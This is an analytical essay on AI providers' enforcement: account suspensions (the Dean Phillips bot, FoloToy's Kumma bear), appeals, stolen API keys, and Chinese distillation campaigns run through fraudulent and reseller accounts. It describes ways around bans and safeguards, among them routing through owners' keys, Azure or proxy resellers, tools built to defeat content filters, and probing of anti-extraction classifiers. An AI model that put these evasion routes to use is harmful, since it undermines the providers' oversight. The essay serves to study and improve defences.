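Delphi, a start-up whose platform makes AI clones of real people, built a voice bot of Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging President Biden for the Democratic nomination. Its client was We Deserve Better, a political action committee that supported Phillips. Visitors to the website Dean.Bot could talk to the bot, which came with a notice that it was an AI tool and might get things wrong.

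OpenAI banned the use of its tools for political campaigning and for impersonating people without their consent. It suspended Delphi's account late on 19 January 2024, four days before the New Hampshire primary. Reuters' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Congressman Dean Phillips* (2024) described the suspension as OpenAI's first action over the misuse of its tools in a political campaign.

In this case, publicity clearly came before the suspension. The Washington Post had reported on the bot that week and pointed out that OpenAI's rules banned such uses. Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024) reports that the Post said OpenAI had acted in response to its article. OpenAI should have had a better chance of detecting the bot through monitoring than the rifle, since the bot's instructions presumably named a presidential candidate. But GZERO Media's *AI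 has entered the race to primary Joe Biden* notes that the bot was online for only a few days, so OpenAI had little time to find it.

OpenAI said that the developer had been "knowingly violating" its policies. Delphi said it had mistakenly believed the rules allowed a political committee to make the clone. On the Thursday, Matt Krisiloff, a founder of the committee and a former chief of staff to OpenAI's Sam Altman, told the Post that he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source models after the newspaper asked him about the ban. A version of the bot stayed up until the suspension the next day. Both accounts could be partly true, because Delphi may have started with an honest mistake but had probably learned of the problem before the suspension.

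OpenAI suspended Delphi's account despite the request to switch models. Delphi then apologised to OpenAI and its client, and banned political organisations and individuals from its platform. If Delphi had taken the bot down on Thursday and written to OpenAI the same day, a warning might have been enough, but it's impossible to tell from this case.

Dean.Bot might fare better under Anthropic's current rules, which prohibit systems that falsely appear to come from a real candidate, including undisclosed synthetic media. Delphi could argue that nobody was deceived because of its notice. It couldn't argue that if the bot had phoned voters in Phillips's voice without telling them it was a machine.

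## Suspending a live product and deciding whether to restore it

OpenAI suspended the toy-maker FoloToy, whose talking bear was already on sale to families, in November 2025. The case began on 13 November, when PIRG published its annual report on dangerous toys, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). PIRG had bought four toys with built-in chatbots, a kind sold for children aged 3 to 12. The report found that the toys' safeguards varied in quality and could "break down entirely".

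The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. Owners could choose which AI model it used. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the default, the bear explained bondage and teacher-student role-play, then asked which the user thought would be most fun to explore. Landymore reports in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught* that with a model from the French company Mistral, it told testers where to find knives and pills and how to light a match. OpenAI's suspension could therefore address only part of what PIRG had found.

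FoloToy at first stopped selling only Kumma. Its marketing director promised an internal safety audit and said outside experts would help verify the toys' safety features, Futurism reported. On Friday 14 November, OpenAI confirmed to PIRG that it had suspended the company. FoloToy also told PIRG that it had halted sales of all its products, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*.

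*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (Veltman, 2025) dates the suspension to the following week, but CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice* (2025) reports that PIRG published OpenAI's confirmation on 14 November. OpenAI told Veltman that its rules forbid any use of its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old".

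On 24 November, 11 days after PIRG's report, FoloToy announced that it had begun returning its toys to sale after "a full week" of review and testing. It said it had strengthened its content moderation and added safety rules to its cloud software, but gave no test results and didn't mention OpenAI. R.J. Cross of PIRG thought a week was "on the short side" and said what mattered was whether the toys performed better.

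PIRG later retested the bear and found it "better behaved". FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* quotes that phrase as outside validation, though the bear did so badly in the first test that improving on it is a low standard. Combs (2025) reported that PIRG acknowledged FoloToy's changes but still had larger concerns about the toy industry.

It's hard to tell how much of this improvement OpenAI's suspension caused. FoloToy said in a LinkedIn post that it was the only one of three start-ups in PIRG's report to stop sales of its own accord, according to Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*. The bad publicity a month before Christmas gave the company good reason to act even if it had kept its access to GPT-4o.

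### Which model powered the bear afterwards

Soon after the bear returned to sale, FoloToy's settings page offered owners two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, took this as a sign that the suspension was over. Neither company answered his questions about it.

FoloToy's website listed a chatbot from a different supplier, Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP report published by eNCA. The South China Morning Post's *Singapore firm’s AI teddy bear returns after raising eyebrows over sex fetishes* reported the same but also relied on the website, so the two articles amount to one piece of evidence.

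Both observations could be accurate. The bear may have used Coze by default and listed OpenAI's models as alternatives, and a model's appearance in the menu doesn't prove that requests to it succeeded. OpenAI's statement in March 2026 that FoloToy was still cut off is the most direct evidence of OpenAI's decision, and it makes a formal reinstatement in November unlikely. The toy could still have been reaching OpenAI's models by another route.

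FoloToy's *Using Your Own API* suggests two possible ways around the suspension. Kumma sends sound to a server, which uses three services to turn speech into text, write an answer and turn the answer back into speech. Technically minded owners can run this server themselves with their own API key, in which case OpenAI would see the owner's account instead of FoloToy's. The server also supports OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure, where Microsoft does the monitoring. No public evidence shows that FoloToy used either method.

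The same design makes it easy to change suppliers. Many AI companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so whoever runs the server can switch by editing the supplier's address, the model's name and the key, then restarting the server. This might take a few minutes, although checking that the new model is safe for children would take much longer. If FoloToy did move its bear to Coze, OpenAI lost its influence over the product while families could still buy it. By contrast, Amazon's removal of AI toys in December 2026, which Ulanoff reported, applies whichever model a toy uses, but only in Amazon's shop.

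People outside the AI companies have continued to find unsafe toys. In December 2025, PIRG reported that a talking rabbit made by Alilo, supposedly powered by a smaller version of GPT-4o, also discussed bondage with testers. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that testers took about 20 minutes to reach sexual topics with the rabbit, compared with ten for Kumma.

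Another problem is that a provider can't look up a customer by name when nobody knows who made the product. In a 2026 BBC test, a plush toy for three-year-olds answered a question about sex with a reply meant for someone at risk of self-harm, and nobody could find out who made the toy (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). Testers could help by giving likely providers the exact wording and time of the conversation, so the providers could search their logs before deleting them.

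### What happens when a key stops working

The effect of a suspension depends on how much of the product runs through the account. FoloToy's server can use OpenAI to transcribe a child's question, write an answer and produce a voice. A suspension would stop all three steps if the server used OpenAI for each of them. If it used OpenAI only to write answers, the toy would still record and transcribe the question but would have nothing to play back.

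The provider usually can't warn the people affected, because it has no contact details for them. A child would hear silence or a prerecorded error message from the developer. Parents might blame the internet connection or a flat battery. Only the developer can tell them what has happened, and it may not want to announce that it broke its supplier's safety rules.

Developers can prepare by connecting a second model supplier that takes over when the first one fails. This protects customers from ordinary outages and is good engineering for a product such as an invoice sorter. But if a children's product is suspended as unsafe, an automatic switch could expose the same children to an untested model within seconds. A safer design would distinguish suspensions from outages and, after a suspension, play a fixed message until someone had investigated.

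A suspension can also cut a developer off from its data and bills. After a ban, Anthropic lets people on its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans log in to export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. It doesn't list API customers among them, so a business should keep its own copies of prompts, test results and logs. OpenAI answers questions about refunds and cancellations by email during a temporary suspension, but handles the appeal separately.

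### How a customer appeals

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer several routes, and a customer has to choose the one that fits the restriction.

| Restriction | How to contest it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI warning | Link in the warning email, or an appeal form if the customer can't open the email |
| OpenAI temporary suspension | Link in the suspension email |
| OpenAI permanent closure | Link in the closure email, or a separate closure form |
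| OpenAI restriction after a suspected break-in | OpenAI's support team |
| Anthropic warning | Email to Anthropic with account details |
| Anthropic account ban | Form available after logging in to the banned account |
| Anthropic hold on an organisation | "Request a review" button on the restricted-account page |

OpenAI asks customers appealing a warning or closure for their user and organisation IDs and an explanation of why its decision was wrong. If someone else may have used the account, the customer should add the dates and the steps taken to secure it. OpenAI doesn't promise a decision by a set date. Anthropic warned in its instructions that replies were taking longer than normal because of a recent product launch.

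Both appeal procedures work best for a customer that did nothing wrong. Anthropic invites appeals from people who feel that it has "wrongly" suspended them, and OpenAI asks customers to explain what it got wrong. FoloToy could hardly have argued that OpenAI had made a mistake. It needed a way to accept the suspension as correct and report that it had since repaired the toy. Anthropic's commercial terms do provide for restoring access after a repair, but its appeal instructions don't specify what evidence of the repair it would accept.

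### When the customer is the victim

Businesses also lose access after someone steals their keys. There is little public evidence about these cases, and most of it comes from the customers. *Urgent* (2026), a post on Google's cloud-security forum, describes one such case from April 2026. Google suspended the writer's project for activity consistent with "hijacked resources", which took a live app offline. The writer searched the app's settings for a leaked key but found none.

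The writer needed the project's logs to find the key and the credentials page to disable it, but the suspension blocked both. Every attempt to open the credentials page led back to the suspension notice, and an appeal had gone unanswered for more than a week. Another customer replied with a similar complaint and reported an unexpected bill of 5,500 rupees. Nobody has verified either complaint, and the posts don't show how often this happens or how it ended.

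The problem is believable, though, because the provider may be unable to tell the victim from the thief. If Google left the credentials page open, a thief with the owner's password could use it to create new keys. Locking everything stops the thief but also keeps the owner from making the repair that would justify lifting the suspension.

A provider could avoid this deadlock by disabling every key and letting the verified owner only read the logs and delete old credentials. OpenAI tells owners who suspect a break-in to change their password and replace any exposed keys, or to contact support if they can't log in. In principle, this separates victims of theft from rule-breakers, but it helps only if support responds quickly.

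Some disputes are about what a customer knew. An appeal reviewer who saw only the API traffic from Delphi's clone of Dean Phillips would have struggled to tell whether Delphi had misread OpenAI's rules or knowingly broken them. Emails between Delphi and its client would have been better evidence, so there is good reason to let customers submit documents as well as an explanation.

### How quickly and how widely to cut access

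Suppose 2,000 families use an AI bear once a day, and one conversation in 500 turns sexual. During a seven-day notice period, children would have 28 such conversations. An immediate suspension would prevent them, but also stop 13,972 harmless ones. Few parents would object to losing the bear's conversations for a week to prevent those 28, so immediate suspension is easy to defend.

Immediate suspension is harder to justify if people depend on the product. If a clinic uses a model to translate patients' answers during night shifts, suddenly losing it could harm patients, even if the developer had broken a rule about record-keeping. Advance notice would give the clinic time to bring in interpreters. The provider could also block the prohibited use immediately and leave translation running until a deadline.

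FoloToy's case shows why a provider may suspend a whole account over one product. PIRG's findings concerned one toy, the Kumma bear, but FoloToy ran its safety rules in a shared cloud system, and one of its first steps was to audit every toy it sold. OpenAI had reason to suspect that the other toys had the same weakness. A company that sells a toy bear and an unrelated invoice sorter should be able to keep the sorter running if the two products use separate keys and the provider can see that they share no code.

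After a theft, how much the provider should suspend depends on what the thief took. If it was a single API key, disabling that key should be enough. If the thief has an administrator's password, the provider needs to freeze key creation throughout the account, at least until the owner regains control.

### A permanent ban or a way back

A permanent ban suits an operation that exists to break the rules, such as the studio behind the fake dating apps. Permanently banning a business that was careless also has some advantages. A permanent ban takes little work to administer, and other developers may take the rules more seriously if they could lose a supplier for good. A provider that lets a toy-maker back also takes on some responsibility for judging its repairs, and may look foolish if the next tester finds that the toy still talks about bondage.

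A developer that has no chance of regaining access has little reason to show the provider its logs, admit how the product failed or pay for new tests. It can move the product to another provider, as FoloToy's website suggests it did. Offering to restore access on conditions gives the original provider some influence over how the product is fixed, though less if the developer can switch providers quickly.

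I expect the offer to matter most where the provider's model is clearly better than the alternatives or where changing models requires months of new testing.

### Naming the customer

OpenAI confirmed FoloToy's suspension after PIRG had named the company. Once a customer is named, parents can stop using its product, shops can check whether they sell it, and other AI companies can check whether they also supply models for it. Landymore reported Cross's argument that the public has an interest in knowing which AI models people are dealing with. That information would have helped parents, since the bear's answers differed between model suppliers.

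A provider has the strongest reason to keep a suspension private before it has heard from the customer. A false accusation can outlast the suspension, especially for a small company with few other search results. Publicity can also alert a criminal network while investigators are still looking for its other accounts. In the meantime, the provider could privately tell a shop or a regulator. It could name the product publicly if families were still using it and the developer refused to warn them.

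Once a provider has named a customer, it should say when the customer's status changes. OpenAI announced FoloToy's suspension but didn't explain what happened next, so a reporter had to infer it from a settings menu. A sentence saying that access remained suspended would have settled whether OpenAI had approved the return of FoloToy's bear.

### What a sound decision to restore access would require

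The provider first needs to know why the product failed. With Kumma, the cause could have been GPT-4o itself, FoloToy's standing instructions to it or a filter that missed the answers. FoloToy told PIRG that it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters, so that system was an obvious place to look. The developer should explain which part failed and what it changed, because a reviewer can't judge the repair from a statement like "We strengthened our safeguards."

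Someone independent of the developer should then test the complete product, with the same model, instructions and filter that children will use. Short tests would miss failures like Alilo's, which took about 20 minutes to appear. The tests should also include ordinary conversation for a young child. PIRG's researchers accepted that young children were unlikely to say "kink" to a teddy bear, and a product that passes tests using adult vocabulary could still mishandle a question about where babies come from.

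The number of tests matters as well. If a fraction *p* of conversations go wrong, the chance that *n* independent test conversations all go well is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a product fails in one in 1,000 conversations, the chance of seeing no failures falls to about 5% after 3,000 conversations. So 3,000 clean tests would give reasonable confidence that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, provided the tests resembled real use. At 20 minutes each, they would take one person 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks. Software simulating a child could run 50 at a time and finish in 20 hours, leaving people to check the results and try the harder cases. FoloToy's week was therefore long enough for serious testing, but the company hasn't shown that it did any on this scale.

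Even a rate just under one in 1,000 could mean almost two bad conversations a day among the 2,000 families in the earlier example. The provider could restore access to a few hundred toys first, require a safety identifier for each one and have staff review every serious flag for a month. It should agree with the developer in advance on what would trigger another suspension, and name a person to contact about false alarms.

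Someone other than the person who ordered the suspension should decide whether to restore access and record the reasons. If the provider refuses, it should tell the developer which condition is unmet and when they can reapply. If it agrees, the approval should cover only the version that passed the tests, and the developer should have to repeat them before changing the model, instructions or filter.

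## Keeping banned customers from returning

A toy-maker can repair its product and apply for reinstatement, but a customer with no hope of getting access back can return under another name. Providers ban accounts, which they identify by details such as email addresses, payment cards, API keys and the IP addresses that use those keys. A provider can block all of these and still fail to recognise the same person who returns the next day with new ones.

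Companies are even harder to keep out, because any employee, subsidiary or supplier can open an account. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so its rules already excluded the technology company Alibaba and the AI developer Moonshot before it closed any of their accounts. Yet Anthropic attributes to the two companies more than 174 million exchanges (each a prompt and the model's answer) with Claude between May and July 2026.

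### The ways back

A banned customer's simplest way to return is to open a new account with false details. Identity checks make this harder but not impossible. The customer can also go through a proxy reseller, which sells the use of a pool of accounts. The provider sees only the reseller's accounts, many of them opened with false identities or stolen cards. Resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

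A banned customer who has stolen an honest customer's API key doesn't need an account. Banned customers can also reach the same model through a different cloud platform, where the model's developer may not see the traffic. Reseller networks already spread their requests over Anthropic's own API and other companies' clouds, so blocking them on one doesn't stop them from using the others.

A company that wants only the model's answers can buy them second-hand. Some resellers and other intermediaries save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime trained on transcripts from such vendors. Banning SenseTime's accounts could not have prevented this, because other people had asked the questions.

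### Distillation campaigns

Most of the public evidence on banned customers who return concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects when a competitor covertly distils Claude on an industrial scale. Such a campaign needs far more outputs than a fraud does, so it has to keep getting new accounts for months, which leaves a lot of evidence.

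In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, whose campaign it found while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

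In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic next accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives the letter's figures as almost 25,000 accounts and more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

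The accusation didn't end the campaign. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. If the letter's count was complete, at least 122 million of these came after 5 June, an average of about 2.2 million a day, up from 640,000 a day before. But the letter may have missed some earlier traffic that Anthropic found later.

Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using. Anthropic reports that Alibaba "quickly shifted its traffic" to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and the phone-maker Xiaomi, so the companies were probably customers of the same resellers.

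The September report gives separate totals for five companies, over periods of different lengths. The daily averages below make them easier to compare.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
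| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

In February, Anthropic had attributed a total of about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have sent that many in just over four hours.

### Moonshot as a hidden integrator

Moonshot sells access to its own Kimi models. Over one ten-day period, according to Anthropic, it forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if they came from Kimi. It also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In effect, Moonshot was an integrator that Anthropic had never agreed to supply, and its customers were using Claude without knowing it.

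The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. That averages about 56 requests per account over the ten days, or fewer than six a day. The accounts may also have carried other traffic, but Moonshot's requests alone would not have triggered a threshold set to catch busy accounts.

Anthropic had almost no influence over the people who wrote these requests. It believes that one of them was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and that this user uploaded surveillance-camera data to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. If an ordinary integrator had such a user, Anthropic could ask the integrator to close the user's account. Here Anthropic could only ban the accounts that relayed the requests, and Moonshot could presumably then answer the same user with Kimi.

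The arrangement also exposed data from Moonshot's customers. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company sent internal code and working credentials to what looked like a Chinese model, but they went to an American company. Anthropic said it didn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding. DeepSeek allegedly also forwarded requests from selected users who reached its models through other companies' coding tools.

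A business that buys a model can partly protect itself by asking who will process its requests. In the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, 林 (2026) advised companies to ask suppliers which firms handle their data and when those suppliers switch to another model. This relies on the supplier's honesty, but a false answer in a contract would at least give the customer grounds for a claim.

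According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this that the service is meant to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, though a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can easily get them elsewhere.

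### How strong are the attributions?

林 reported that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September accusations and that DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside office hours. Alibaba had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted an expert, Tian Feng, who said the allegations were meant to slow China's progress in AI. Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months after the article was published.

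China's Ministry of Commerce has defended the companies. In July, it denied that they had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's introduction to its translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. In September, the ministry called the American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*.

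Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions. In February, it said it had linked accounts through IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata (information attached to a request other than its text). It said some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic published none of the underlying records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

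When customers share a reseller's pool of accounts, investigators are less certain how many exchanges each company made than which companies used the pool. If one account carries requests from Alibaba, DeepSeek and a student in Shanghai, investigators have to sort them by content and timing. They could correctly identify Alibaba as a user and still attribute some of DeepSeek's exchanges to it.

Some evidence comes from outside the providers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). The findings make the general claim much harder to dismiss, but they don't confirm that a particular company controlled a particular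 set of accounts.

The most disputed accusation came in July, when the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said Moonshot had stolen American technology to build its Kimi K3 model. Other US officials said it had distilled Claude Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several AI experts called the claims "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output has no copyright. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked that the company must have trained K3 in 15 days, because Fable became public on 1 July and K3 followed on 15 July.

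Xian's dates omit Fable's first release in June, which eWeek indicates ended in restrictions on 12 June. Moonshot could also have added Fable's answers in the last stage of training, which takes much less time than the whole process. But Anthropic's own report offers little support for the claim. It mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is by Zhipu.

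The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI nevertheless repeated the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. They may have had intelligence that Anthropic lacked, but parts of their advisory are careless. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, although both came out later that year. Its list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so nobody needs an account to use it.

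### Stolen keys

When a thief uses an honest customer's key, the customer gets the bill. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters took a company's AI keys from the systems of its software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform and kept attacking a nonprofit they had already breached.

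The company may not have been careless, since the theft happened at a supplier. But a key that expired every seven days, as Anthropic requires for some of its cybersecurity customers, would have stopped working at least two weeks earlier unless the thieves could also steal its replacement. A spending alert might have helped too, although an attack that uses little text can add too little to a large company's bill to be noticed.

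Disabling a stolen key is easy once someone notices the theft, but it does little to stop a group with a steady supply of stolen keys. Microsoft faced this problem with the network it calls Storm-2139.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' keys for its Azure OpenAI service to produce illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. A group had collected the keys, which customers had left exposed on public websites. Some members built tools to get past the service's safeguards, others adapted and sold the tools, and the buyers made images, many of which were sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

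Microsoft could close the access it controlled, but the group's tools and sales operation were elsewhere. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published in February, named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations.

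The lawsuit gave Microsoft information as well as the website. After the court unsealed the case in January, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and one claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users. Others published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft took the reaction as a sign that the lawsuit was a strong deterrent, but arguments in a chat channel are weak evidence that the abuse fell, and the company gave no figures for key theft before and after.

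About five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit. A court order is therefore a poor substitute for disabling a key, though it can affect things the provider doesn't control, such as a reseller's website. It is also less useful against defendants in countries that won't enforce an American judgment.

### What a replacement account costs

Bans on reseller accounts work mainly by forcing the reseller to buy or create new ones. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 each. If a new account cost $5 and lasted three days before Anthropic closed it, it would carry about 2,600 exchanges, and the bans would add about 0.2 cents to the cost of each.

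If an account costs *A*, lasts *L* days and carries *q* exchanges a day, the added cost per exchange is:

*A* / (*Lq*)

The price and the lifetime are guesses, so the table varies both and keeps the rate at 860 exchanges a day.

| Price of an account | Lasts 30 days | Lasts 3 days | Lasts 1 day | Lasts 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 0.02 cents | 0.2 cents | 0.6 cents | 14 cents |
| $50 | 0.2 cents | 1.9 cents | 5.8 cents | $1.40 |
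| $500 | 1.9 cents | 19 cents | 58 cents | $14 |

Replacing accounts would have added about 0.2 cents to the cost of each exchange, or about $290,000 for 151 million exchanges, which a company of Alibaba's size would hardly notice. If accounts had cost $50 and lasted a day, replacing them would have added nearly $9 million.

Whether that is enough depends on how much the answers are worth to the operator. Suppose the operator would give up if bans added more than 5 cents per exchange. To make that happen, Anthropic would have to close a $5 account within about three hours, a $50 account within 28 hours, or a $500 account within a little more than 11 days. Automated systems might be able to act within three hours, but they would wrongly ban many customers. Eleven days would give a person time to look at the evidence.

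Anthropic's totals allow a rough check on the assumed account lifetime. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and the campaign in the June letter averaged about 1,150. If each account costs $5, that adds about 0.7 or 0.4 cents per exchange, which is somewhat more than in the first example but still very little. The true cost would be lower if many of the accounts were still working when Anthropic stopped counting.

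The cost of replacing banned accounts depends as much on how many exchanges each account carries as on how long it lasts. Moonshot's forwarded requests averaged 56 per account over ten days. If each account had cost $5, carried no other traffic and been closed at the end of that period, replacing them would have added 9 cents per request, over 40 times as much as in the Alibaba example. A provider can raise an operator's costs by detecting busy accounts sooner, even if it doesn't find quiet ones any faster. Resellers can limit the added cost by running several customers' traffic through each account.

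The timing of bans also matters. Closing 5,000 accounts on the same day would cost the operator only $25,000 at $5 per account, but if replacing them took ten days, the operator would also lose 30 million exchanges at Alibaba's peak rate. Alibaba avoided most of that delay because it had a second pool. To interrupt the campaign, Anthropic would have had to find both pools and close them at the same time.

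None of this deters someone who needs only a few answers. A fraud gang can send 500 messages from one account, and may be willing to pay $500 if it expects to take thousands from a single victim. A thief with a supply of stolen keys may pay almost nothing for another.

### Making it harder to come back

Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious reseller accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning each one separately. Accounts that have not yet done anything conspicuous are therefore banned sooner. The approach also risks linking accounts by mistake, especially when unrelated people share a reseller.

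Stricter verification makes accounts harder to get. In February, Anthropic tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, the routes that fraudsters used most often. It can also require an identity check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious customers spares most honest ones, but it may miss an operator that spreads its traffic thinly across many accounts. Anthropic hasn't published how many accounts fail these checks.

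Providers can also make the answers less valuable to a competitor. Claude now gives a summary of its internal reasoning, which is less useful for training than the full version. Fable 5.1 limits how new API accounts can alter earlier parts of a conversation. Anthropic has also built classifiers to detect and block attempts to extract the reasoning. One lab sent over 12,000 requests to test what would get past these defences. Most failed, but the lab used the successful methods in a larger campaign.

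The clearest sign that such measures work is that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities because Fable's safeguards made the attempt so unproductive. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Providers can reduce this displacement by warning each other. Anthropic shares indicators from distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Providers have to share quickly, because a list of closed accounts is little use once the reseller has replaced them. Details that are harder to change, such as the company behind a payment account, stay useful for longer. A wrong entry could cut an honest customer off from several providers at once, so each provider needs to check the evidence before it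 acts.

In April 2026, the White House said it would share information on distillation with AI companies and help them coordinate, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported Kratsios' argument that models built through distillation might not keep up as detection improved. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers.

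In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known internationally as Z.ai). They recommended that American AI companies look for warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also recommended comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and services that offer many companies' models, which could expose a campaign that looks small to each provider. The agencies said some campaigns automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

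Their remaining, riskier recommendation is that providers "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the stolen data is less useful. A distiller can replace a closed account within hours, but it may go on collecting altered answers for weeks without noticing. An honest customer that the provider has wrongly suspected may not notice either. A clinic, for example, would see an error if its account were suspended and could appeal, but it may never find out that its answers about drug doses have become slightly worse. A provider could reduce the danger by withholding detail from its answers without making them less accurate, and by having a person confirm the suspicion first.

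There are few signs yet that these measures have reduced distillation overall. Between Anthropic's February and September disclosures, the number of exchanges it attributed to Moonshot rose from 3.4 million to 23 million, and the number for DeepSeek rose about 80-fold. Better detection could explain much of the increase, and the disclosures cover different periods. But Moonshot and DeepSeek were still accessing Claude in July, five months after Anthropic publicly accused them.

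## Judging enforcement from published figures

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. Its half-yearly figures go back to July 2024 and also cover appeals and the bans it overturned. The table combines Anthropic's updates of February 2025, August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, and adds three rates calculated from its rounded figures.

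| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Appeals that succeeded | Overturned per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

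Users appealed about 3.5% of Anthropic's bans, except in early 2025. The share of appeals that succeeded stayed between 3% and 4% until the end of 2025, then more than tripled. As a result, Anthropic overturned about one ban in 270 in the latest half-year, up from one in 850 in the previous half-year.

### Why appeals don't give the rate of wrongful bans

The figures spread widely on Chinese social media in October 2026. The technology outlet 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026) took the fact that nine in ten appeals failed as a sign that Anthropic would rather ban ten thousand innocent people than let one violator through. It assumed that most people who appealed were developers and heavy users who depend on Claude for work.

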